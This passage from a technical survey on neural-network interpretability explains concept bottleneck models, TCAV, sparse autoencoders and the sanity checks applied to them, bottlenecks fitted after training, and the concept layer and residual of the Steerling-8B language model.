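The two sides disagree partly because they look for different failures. For Almudévar and colleagues, a concept value fails if it reveals anything about the photo beyond the concept, however accurate the model is. Parisini and colleagues look more narrowly for extra information about the answer or the other concepts. By either standard, a minimal bottleneck that drops from 99.9% to 24.9% accuracy succeeds, because the drop shows how little information the concepts contain about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga would count that model as a failure, along with a leaky model that doesn't improve when an expert corrects its concepts. Verghese and colleagues would also count a model as a failure if correcting only some of its concepts makes it worse.

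These standards are closer than they look. As a next step, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one unnamed variable for whatever the concepts miss, so that the named values can carry only what their names say. That is close to a hybrid model with a well-separated residual. Both sides could accept such a design, but a reader would still need to know how much of each answer came from the unnamed part. Madsen and colleagues require this share to be reported in their last condition, and neither concept accuracy nor a good response to corrections reveals it.

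## What can be learned from concepts found after training?

Most developers don't have the human concept labels that a bottleneck like Koh's needs, and many people who want an explanation are working with a network someone else has already trained. They can test whether the network responds to a concept they have in mind, use a program to search its hidden layers for candidate concepts, or replace its last layers with a bottleneck.

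### Concept activation vectors

Suppose a user wants to know whether an image network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, although nobody ever gave it a label for stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors":

1. The user collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos. For some concepts, 30 photos from a search engine were enough.
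2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the values in one hidden layer, *f*(*x*).
3. It fits a linear classifier that tells the two sets apart from these values. Researchers call such a classifier a *probe*. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped photos, is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each zebra photo, it calculates how fast the network's zebra output *h* rises when the hidden values move slightly along *v*:

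*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which *S* is above zero. If *S* is positive for 87 out of 100 photos, the score is 0.87. Only the sign of *S* counts, so the score would be the same if stripes had a tiny effect on each of the 87 photos. A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that stripes make up 87% of the evidence for a zebra.

Any two sets of photos will produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photos, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Meaningless directions should average about 0.5, because they are as likely to point towards "zebra" as away from it. If the 500 scores average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is over 80 standard errors above 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, the test rejected "dotted"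 as a concept for zebras even though the concept's score was high. With so many runs, though, an average of 0.52 would also pass easily, so passing is evidence of a consistent influence but not of a large one.

TCAV is mainly a tool for interpretability. The analyst needs access to the hidden values, but the result describes how the network behaves for a whole class, not how its layers detect stripes. Kim and colleagues confirmed some obvious links, such as red with fire engines. They also found unwelcome ones, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron", although the network's training labels did not include gender.

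The probe in step 3 can show that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. For example, a layer might have two values, *a*₁ for dry grass and *a*₂ for stripes, and the network might calculate its zebra output as 3*a*₁. A probe could then read stripes perfectly from *a*₂, even though changing *a*₂ would not affect the output. Step 4 is meant to detect this, because *S* is zero for every photo if *v* points exactly along *a*₂.

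But *v* may not point exactly along *a*₂. If the striped photos also happen to contain more grass than the random ones, the classifier will use both values and might produce *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for every zebra, and the TCAV score is the maximum, 1.0, even though the network doesn't use the concept. Drawing new random photos won't reveal the error, because the grass is in the concept photos, which stay the same.

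Kim and colleagues give an example of how much a vector depends on the photos used to create it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties. They suggest sorting pictures this way to find biases in the example photos. A user who skips this check doesn't know whether the classifier picked up what the photos were supposed to have in common. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) is about a further worry, adversarial attacks on tools of this kind.

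### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can test only concepts that a user thinks of. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for concepts without being given a list. The method relies on the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than a layer has values, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time.

The autoencoder is a small separate network, trained on the hidden values *x* of the network under study. Its encoder turns *x* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

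*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc·*x* + *b*), *x̂* = *W*_dec·*z*,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ·Σ|*z*_j|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. For example, the point (3, 3) on a map is three units east plus three units north, or about 4.2 units north-east. Both descriptions are exact, but using east and north adds 6λ to the loss, while using north-east adds only about 4.2λ. If many points lie in that direction, training will tend to give "north-east" its own feature.

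The features have no names at first. In the usual automated procedure, a language model reads up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second model then uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate the feature. The second model's accuracy is the feature's interpretability score, and random guessing would score 0.5.

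Researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope to make the network itself more transparent by breaking an unreadable layer into features with plain meanings, a property Lipton calls decomposability. This works only if the network actually uses those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard tests can't establish this.

The first test used artificial data, so the right answer was known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four popular designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The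 closely related BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

Nobody knows which features an autoencoder should find in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines that were restricted in what they could learn. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and autoencoders with 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 values. One baseline kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another kept the encoder fixed. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

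The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary training. It scored 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out a known concept, such as positive sentiment, with a single feature. It scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of editing facts. In this test, the experimenters swap some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

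This baseline is only partly random, however, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder trains freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts almost at right angles to any particular feature, and turning 37 degrees towards that feature raises the cosine to about 0.6. The completely frozen versions did clearly worse on reconstruction (0.58 and 0.60) and on editing (roughly 0.57 to 0.63), so scores on those two tests do depend on learning. Scores on the single-concept test hardly do, since a decoder with fixed random directions equalled the ordinary one at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

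Other work also casts doubt on the tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Presumably the features pick up regularities in the text, which even a random network passes along. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of quality measures and recommended dropping two of them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found the same gap that affects probes. Its screening test correctly rejected all 16 sets of fake features, but a feature's strong association with a word only imperfectly predicted whether the feature had a specific effect on the model's output. Some features without such an effect may have lacked the role that their names suggest, or the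 intervention may have failed to detect it.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) is the most direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues. When it removed features and measured the consequences, a trained autoencoder beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by a factor of only 1.19. That small lead depended on how tightly the experimenters froze the baseline. The trained directions had also moved far from their starting points, to a median cosine of 0.23, which is evidence, at least in this set-up, against Korznikov and colleagues' suspicion that directions barely move.

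Training autoencoders repeatedly provides stronger evidence that they find something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, each from a different random start. On average, a feature from one run had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the others. Matches this close would almost never occur in a space with hundreds of dimensions if features just stayed near their random starting points. Removing the stable features also damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

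The unstable features rarely come back individually, but together they cover much the same region of the space in each run, so they aren't pure noise. Two surveyors could map the same field equally well with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. But a user who takes each named feature to be a part of the network would get different parts from each run. A feature's description gives a hint about its stability, because the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and only 11% of those of stable ones.

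The 75% figure doesn't generalise to every set-up. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which used other language models and required matches to be mutual, found that fewer than 4% of features had a match in a second run. In image networks, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a feature carried over to its match in another run. It did for 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs in three settings, and for none of 4,608 pairs matched at random. So some features have reproducible effects, but the proportion varies so much that users have to check it for their own network. Reproducible features could also reflect the training text rather than how the network processes it, and repeated runs can't rule this out.

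*Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for the more modest purpose of finding concepts that nobody had thought of, such as an unsuspected source of bias in a model's outputs. It accepts that they may do worse than simpler tools when the user already knows which concept to look for. An auditor can use a feature as a lead and test the suspicion on new inputs, without assuming that the feature is a true part of the network.

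### Bottlenecks fitted to a finished network

Developers can also build a bottleneck on top of a trained network and get the concept labels from another model. For a *label-free* bottleneck, a language model first lists concepts that might help to identify each class. CLIP then converts each training photo and concept description into a list of numbers, and scores every photo against every concept by cosine similarity. The developer trains a concept layer on the existing network to reproduce these scores, then fits a linear head with few non-zero weights. *Post-hoc* bottlenecks can skip training the concept layer and feed CLIP's scores straight into the head.

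The result is a new model with a transparent head. Its explanations describe its own answers, not those of the original network. Whether people can understand those answers depends on the concept names, and the developer relies on a second opaque network to match names such as "striped breast" to images.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested how well such networks label concepts. They gave every model the same human-made list of concepts to compare its labels with people's. On computer-generated pictures of simple objects (Shapes3D), CLIP's labels had an average precision of 0.32, meaning that about a third of the concepts it marked as present were there. The best labeller for celebrity faces (CelebA) reached 0.69. On bird photographs (CUB), the object detector Grounding DINO reached 0.97.

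They then compared four bottlenecks. The first learns from human labels, LaBo feeds CLIP's scores directly to the head, the label-free model works as described above, and VLG-CBM learns from Grounding DINO's labels. The answer scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of true cases found. On both measures, 1 is a perfect score.

| Bottleneck | Shapes3D: answers | Shapes3D: concepts | CelebA: answers | CelebA: concepts | CUB: answers | CUB: concepts |
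|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On birds, the label-free model's answers were almost as good as the human-labelled model's, but its concept score was only 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the human-labelled model. Debole and colleagues conclude that accurate answers do not guarantee accurate concepts. The score of 0.25 is puzzling because they describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.25 would therefore mean that the model usually ranks photos without a concept above photos with it. It seems safer to use these scores to rank the models than to treat them as absolute measures of accuracy.

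Leakage explains some of the good answers. On Shapes3D, the label-free model scored 0.64 out of a maximum of 1 on the paper's leakage measure. But a low leakage score doesn't mean that the concepts' names are right. On birds, the label-free model scored only 0.01, lower than the human-labelled model's 0.10, even though its concepts matched the labels much less well.

Published label-free models usually get better results on birds than this because they use far larger vocabularies, of up to ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list lets the head recover the answer even when the concepts mean little. Such bottlenecks can still reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fitted a plain linear classifier to the same CLIP values that their three bottlenecks used, and it was more accurate than all three on both clean and damaged photos.

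A small amount of human labelling may fix much of the problem. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) asked experts to label a few examples, then used a statistical model called a Gaussian process to spread those labels to photos that the vision-language network represents as similar. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those of bottlenecks guided by machine labels alone, even when the experts had labelled only 1% of the data.

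*AnyBottle* avoids naming concepts in advance by drawing its candidates from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, the program adds the candidate *j* with the highest value of

‖*c*_jᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*_j‖,

where *c*_j lists the candidate's values across all the training examples and *R* is the part of the reference classifier's outputs that the chosen concepts can't yet reproduce. Suppose the bottleneck's output is too low by 2 on the first of three photos, right on the second, and too high by 1 on the third, so that *R* = (2, 0, −1). A concept present only in the first photo scores 2. A concept equally present in all three scores 1/√3, or 0.58, because it would help with one error and worsen the other.

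On AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, 94 concepts chosen in this way gave the same accuracy, 90.4%, as a linear classifier using all 31,477 active features. On photos, a bottleneck needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence that a photo showed a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% confidence on a difficult photo of a polar bear. When Stammer and colleagues picked concepts at random, the bottlenecks needed 231 on average instead of 145 and were slightly less accurate.

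Stammer and colleagues describe the aim as faithfulness to the reference classifier, not correctness. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, the bottleneck will tend to reproduce it, and they hope a short list of concepts makes the shortcut easier to spot. But the bottleneck is only loosely faithful, because the program chooses concepts to match the reference classifier and then trains the final head on the correct answers. In one test on medical abstracts, a weak reference classifier was right only about 28% of the time, while the bottleneck reached 44%. The improvement is useful, but one this large means the bottleneck can't be a faithful account of the classifier it replaces.

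### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin reasons that if a simple model used to explain a complicated one always agreed with it, the complicated one would be unnecessary. If the two agree in only 90% of cases, then for one person in ten the explanation gives reasons for a decision the complicated model didn't make. Even when they agree, the reasons can be wrong, as in Rudin's arrest example.

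Rudin also disputes that giving up the black box usually reduces accuracy, at least when the data are tables of meaningful entries such as age and number of past offences. This argument is less helpful for photographs. *AnyBottle* comes close to what Rudin recommends, since it replaces an opaque classifier with a readable one that is often about as accurate. But it replaces only the top of the system, and the image network underneath remains as complex as before.

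The dilemma assumes that an explanation must be able to replace the whole model. TCAV measures only whether moving a network's activations towards a concept tends to raise the output for a class. That result can be correct without making the network superfluous, because it doesn't reproduce any of the network's outputs.

Kim and colleagues used networks for which they roughly knew the right answer to test whether TCAV's answers are true. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photos with captions printed on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on photos without captions, where only a network that had relied on the picture would do well. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions did better on photos without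 captions, and TCAV gave the picture a higher score in those networks. This is good evidence for TCAV when two concepts are clearly separate, but the test didn't cover concepts that usually occur together, such as stripes and dry grass.

An experiment on the same networks also supported Rudin's worry that explanations can mislead. Fifty people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the output. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Kim and colleagues did not run the same test of people's judgments with TCAV.

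A limited answer can still be useful in medicine. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a high score at grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often graded mild cases too high. The doctor they consulted wanted to make the network give this sign less weight at grade 1. TCAV offers no way to do this, because the network has no concept value to correct, but the network's developers would know what to investigate.

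Rudin's argument is therefore weak against this kind of audit and much stronger when a person is owed a reason for a particular decision. If the TCAV score for aneurysms at some grade is 0.87, a patient with that grade can't tell whether their own eye is in the other 13%. An analyst could calculate *S* for that one photo, but *S* describes the effect of a very small change in the hidden values. The patient would probably want to know whether the network would have given a different grade without the aneurysms.

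## What happens when a language model is built around named concepts?

Post-hoc methods search for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to contain them. A developer who trains a language model from scratch can instead build named concepts into it, as Koh and colleagues did with a bird model. Their model had 112 concepts and 200 possible answers. The job is much bigger for a language model, which may have to write about anything and picks each word from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. In 2026, two research groups published conditions that a model should meet to be called interpretable, and both built language models to go with them.

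### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs name each of their five conditions for causal and semantic faithfulness. Suppose a language model completes "The court found the defendant" with "guilty", and an explanation attributes that word to a concept called "criminal trials".

- *Nativeness*: the concept's value must be part of the calculation that produced "guilty". A probe that reads "criminal trials" off a hidden layer fails, because deleting the probe would leave the output unchanged.
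- *Agreement*: the explanation must predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If it credits the concept with 2.1 points of the word's score, setting the concept to zero must lower the score by 2.1, within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: the edit must be of a kind that the model met in training. Overwriting "defendant" with zeros usually isn't, so the result may only reveal how the model reacts to nonsense.
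- *Interpretation*: the description must fit what the value responds to. If the value also rises for penalty shoot-outs, "criminal trials" is at best half of the right name.
- *Coverage*: the described concepts must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation must report the rest.

Nativeness and agreement concern the model's workings, and an engineer can check both without consulting any reader. Validity concerns whether the edit is a fair test of those workings. Interpretation concerns people's understanding, since a description is useful only if readers take it to mean what the value responds to. Coverage measures the workings, but it also limits what a reader can learn. None of the five conditions requires that anyone be able to predict the model's output. A model could meet them all with a list of accurately named contributions far too long for a person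 to use.

### Three premises about the user

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define interpretability for a user who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time. A model is interpretable for this user if it satisfies three premises.

The first is that concepts mean what the user means by them. If enlarging an apple raises the user's judgement of "size", it must also raise the model's value for "size". Only the direction of the change matters, because the value's units are arbitrary.

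The second premise is that the output cannot change while the concepts stay the same. If the model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the classification. Barbiero and colleagues score violations of this premise by comparing the directions in which the output changes with those in which the concepts change. Suppose an input has two features, shape and background, and the only concept, "round", depends on shape alone. If the output changes along the direction (0.8, 0.6), it depends partly on the background. Its overlap with the concept's direction, (1, 0), is 0.8, so the violation score is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The score would be zero if the output did not depend on the background.

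Finally, the model must combine its concepts in a way that the user can follow. No human can process a rule with a thousand conditions, even if it is well defined. The paper describes each family of simple formulas by a change that leaves its members the same. For linear formulas, the change is to replace the value at each point with the average of the values at an equal distance δ on either side. This leaves *c* the same but turns *c*² into *c*² + δ², the average of (*c* + δ)² and (*c* − δ)². A linear formula with a thousand terms would still be hard to follow, so the user's limits have to determine which families are acceptable.

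The requirements that concepts have a shared meaning and combine simply are about people's understanding. Concepts must also fully determine the output, which is a requirement on how the model works and amounts to Madsen's coverage condition with the threshold set at 100%. Madsen's list has no condition for simplicity.

The premise about shared meaning has a gap because it applies only when the user ranks one object above another. The leaking sparrow model, for example, gives two striped chests the values 0.6 and 0.9 and assigns the birds to different species. A user who judges both chests simply as striped ranks neither above the other, so the model satisfies the premise. It also meets the other two premises, because its output depends only on the concept's value and its score is linear in that value. Madsen's interpretation condition would rule this model out.

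### How Steerling-8B works

Madsen and colleagues applied their conditions to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token (a word or piece of a word) it generates to the prompt, to concepts and to training data.

Like most language models, Steerling-8B contains a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each token using information from other tokens. After 32 layers, the list at each token position is *h*, which contains 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies *h* by a set of weights *W*_y for each token *y* in its vocabulary to get that token's *logit*. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

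Steerling-8B has a concept layer between the transformer and this last step. Two small networks read *h* and give each concept an activation between 0 and 1. There are about 33,700 *known* concepts, which have names and training labels, and about 101,000 *discovered* ones, which have neither. Each concept also has a fixed direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learned in training. The layer multiplies every activation by its concept's direction and adds up the results. Whatever part of *h* this sum fails to reproduce is the residual, ε. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the logit splits exactly into

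logit(*y*) = Σ *k*_i (*K*_i · *W*_y) + Σ *u*_j (*U*_j · *W*_y) + ε · *W*_y,

where *k*_i and *K*_i are the activation and direction of a known concept, and *u*_j and *U*_j those of a discovered one.

Suppose "guilty" has a logit of 5.0. (The numbers are invented.) "Criminal trials" has an activation of 0.7, and its direction adds 3.0 to this word at full strength, so it contributes 2.1. "Formal legal language" contributes 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. A discovered concept adds 0.5 and the residual 1.0:

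5.0 = 2.1 + 1.4 + 0.5 + 1.0.

The residual makes up 20% of the logit, and no concept explains that part. Setting "criminal trials" to zero lowers the logit to 2.9, as the explanation predicts, but only if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recomputed the residual from *h*, the residual would grow by the amount the edit removed, and the logit would return to 5.0.

The real sums are longer, because up to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token in the finished model. An explanation of one word can therefore have 160 terms plus the residual. That is far fewer than 135,000, but a user with the limits Barbiero and colleagues have in mind would still struggle to follow it, especially over a whole paragraph.

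The training labels record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. To compare them with activations at separate tokens, the program calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)...(1 − *k*_n).

Three tokens with activations of 0.5 each give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Other parts of the loss train the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones don't account for, and penalise correlation between the two groups. For much of training, the program also replaced some of the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones. It randomly dropped parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the model would rely less on the residual.

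Steerling-8B also generates text by filling in a block of 64 blanks in any order, whereas most language models add one token after another. It is trained to guess masked tokens, so an input with a missing word resembles what it saw in training. This helps with the validity condition. A program can measure how much "defendant" mattered by comparing the logit when the word is masked with the logit when it is present.

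### The transformer below the concepts

The concept layer holds about 4% of the model's parameters. Anyone with the file can read the activation of 0.7 for "criminal trials" and follow it to the logit, but the transformer that produced the *h* used to compute that activation is as hard to survey as any other transformer of its size. Koh's bird model has the same division between a readable head and an opaque encoder.

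Madsen and colleagues write that inherent interpretability, in their sense, "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". It guarantees that particular questions about the output can be answered, not that every neuron can be explained. For example, if a lawyer asks why the model wrote "guilty", the concept layer can be used to show that the concept "criminal trials" contributed most. If the lawyer then asks why the model classified the passage as being about a criminal trial rather than a civil one, the program can identify influential words in the prompt but can't show the steps in between.

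Tracing an output to training data is even less exact. The program searches about 11 billion stored passages for those most similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues stress that a similar passage did not necessarily cause the output.

### Where the names come from

No one could label a trillion tokens by hand with thousands of concepts, so Madsen and colleagues built an automated system called Atlas. A language model first wrote about 500 million free-form tags for 44 million short passages, and 14 million of the tags were distinct. A program sorted these by meaning into 80,000 groups and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the remaining groups, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left about 33,700 concepts. The team then trained a smaller model to label the whole training text with these concepts.

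The resulting labels are noisy. A language model rated the labels on new passages from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central), and the average was 2.94. Steerling-8B therefore learned concepts such as "criminal trials" from labels on passages that often had a fairly weak connection to the concept.

A language model can also give a fluent name to a meaningless group, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept they listed words with a high *lift*, meaning that a word is much more common in passages with the concept than in general:

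lift = *P*(word | concept) / *P*(word).

If "verdict" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about trials and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2. In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from.

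| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person, from the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library-style classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better than names people had written, and the low scores for wrong names show that the raters weren't just approving any plausible name. But the second phase covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and tested the names against words from the training text, not against activations inside Steerling-8B. The study is evidence that people can understand the vocabulary, but not that the model uses it in the same sense. The study also didn't test whether people could predict or explain what the model wrote.

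The discovered concepts get their names only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes naming each concept by listing the tokens its direction favours most and looking for a theme. The examples include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, and typing errors. Many of these are real patterns that Atlas, which mostly labels topics, would probably miss.

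The discovered concepts are less coherent on average than the known ones. Most known concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure calculated from the model's own numbers, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for discovered ones. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, but the labels it judged came from the same token lists it was shown, so a good fit isn't surprising. Naming a discovered concept is much like naming a sparse-autoencoder feature after the fact, except that the discovered concept is certain to take part in the calculation.

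### What the concept layer costs

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called interpretability a "fixed tax". They trained language models of three sizes with and without a concept layer, using both the usual word-by-word method and the blank-filling one. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with the layer as without it, and larger models lost no more accuracy than smaller ones.

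Madsen and colleagues later made a more detailed comparison, which they report covers three orders of magnitude of computing power. The range is that wide only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations and has no matching model without concepts. The matched runs without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so the two overlap over only a tenfold range.

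Within the measured range, ten times the computing power lowered the prediction error of word-by-word models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For blank-filling models, the reductions were 11% and 15%. Models with concepts therefore seem to improve faster, but Madsen and colleagues suspect that this is misleading. The concept library has a fixed size, and in a network with ten million other parameters it makes up 89% of the total. The smallest models are overloaded with concepts and perform unusually badly, so they have more to gain from growth. The experiments are good evidence that the extra prediction error from using concepts doesn't rise quickly with model size, but they don't establish how large it is at eight billion parameters.

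The team also used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's error. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual error was 2.72, so the model did slightly worse than expected. Because the small models also had concepts, this comparison doesn't show how well Steerling-8B would have done without concepts.

The full-size model is compared only with other developers' models, all of which used two to sixteen times as much computing power. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models, and on a partly different set of six for the models trained further to follow instructions.

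| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the base model comes within about 10% of its peers. This is true of the six peers' average, 57.8, but the model is 23% below the best of them. After instruction training, Steerling-8B is about 26% below the average of the five peers listed, though Madsen and colleagues still call it competitive for its computing budget.

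It isn't clear how much of either gap comes from the concepts. The peers used more computing power and different training text. Steerling-8B's training also had problems unrelated to concepts. Its first training text contained little mathematics or code, and a badly chosen schedule hid too many words late in the run. An extra 150 billion tokens of training repaired much of the damage. LLaDA may be the most natural comparison because it also fills in blanks but has no concept layer. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the layer's effect.

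### How much of a prediction passes through the concepts?

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues divide the size of the concept contributions by the size of all contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs:

share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|).

In the "guilty" example, the share is 4.0 / 5.0 = 80%. Steerling-8B averaged 85% after its main training run, 88% after the extra training and 89% after instruction training. In the small models, the share also tended to rise with computing power.

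These figures count known and discovered concepts together, so a share of 88% doesn't mean that concepts with names from Atlas explain 88% of the output. In the example, the two named concepts account for only 70%. The formula also ignores signs, which can make the residual look smaller. If the known concepts added 9.0, the discovered ones took away 5.0 and the residual added 1.0, the logit would be 5.0 and the residual would supply a fifth of it, but the formula would put the concepts' share at 14/15, or 93%.

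A small residual can also change which word the model writes. Suppose the concepts contribute 4.0 to the score for "guilty" and 4.3 to the score for "liable", while the residual adds 1.0 to "guilty" and 0.2 to "liable". The totals are 5.0 and 4.5, so the model writes "guilty", although it would have written "liable" based on the concepts alone. A reader who saw only the concept contributions for "guilty" would find a sensible list of legal topics and could not tell that the unnamed residual had changed the result.

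The best check is to remove the residual and see what changes. Guide Labs did this with the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the share because it measures the effect on the model's answers. On many benchmarks, though, the model chooses among a few options, which is easier than writing without the residual.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

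Barbiero and colleagues make the boldest claim about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they conclude is "an artefact of model design". They built language models according to their theory and report that these matched equivalent opaque models without compromising interpretability.

A language model that computes its output only from named concepts will make errors if those concepts don't distinguish between prompts that need different answers. Suppose the concepts are "geography", "capital cities" and "European countries", and all three have the same values for the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Madrid is the capital of". The model must then give the same answer to both, so at least one answer will be wrong, however well the rest of the model is designed.

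A developer could add a concept for every country. With enough concepts the model can be accurate, but a person will find it harder to follow how they combine. There could also be leakage, where concept values differ slightly between prompts in a way that identifies the country. Or the developer could add a residual, which can make the whole system as accurate as an opaque one. Barbiero and colleagues include a residual in their treatment of the trade-off, and aim to shield an ideal interpretable model from it while preserving the interpretable properties in the combined model. But wherever the residual changes the answer, the concepts alone no longer determine the output, so the accuracy is that of the combined system, and the concepts fully determine the output of only one part of it.

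Guide Labs' own experiments had similar results. Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, concepts accounted for 100% of every prediction by definition, but the model performed worse throughout. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, and the team kept the residual.

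This result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 experiments, because Ismail and colleagues' design also had no separate residual and yet lost little. The discovered concepts may explain the difference. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues restricted the directions of these concepts to 256 of the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions, which limits how much they can represent of what the known concepts miss. In a separate test, removing this restriction raised the concepts' share from about 80% to 90%. If the restriction is the reason, the earlier models didn't need a residual because their discovered concepts served the same purpose. In both designs, a component that wasn't named in advance represents what the named concepts can't.

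### Does training a readable layer make it less truthful?

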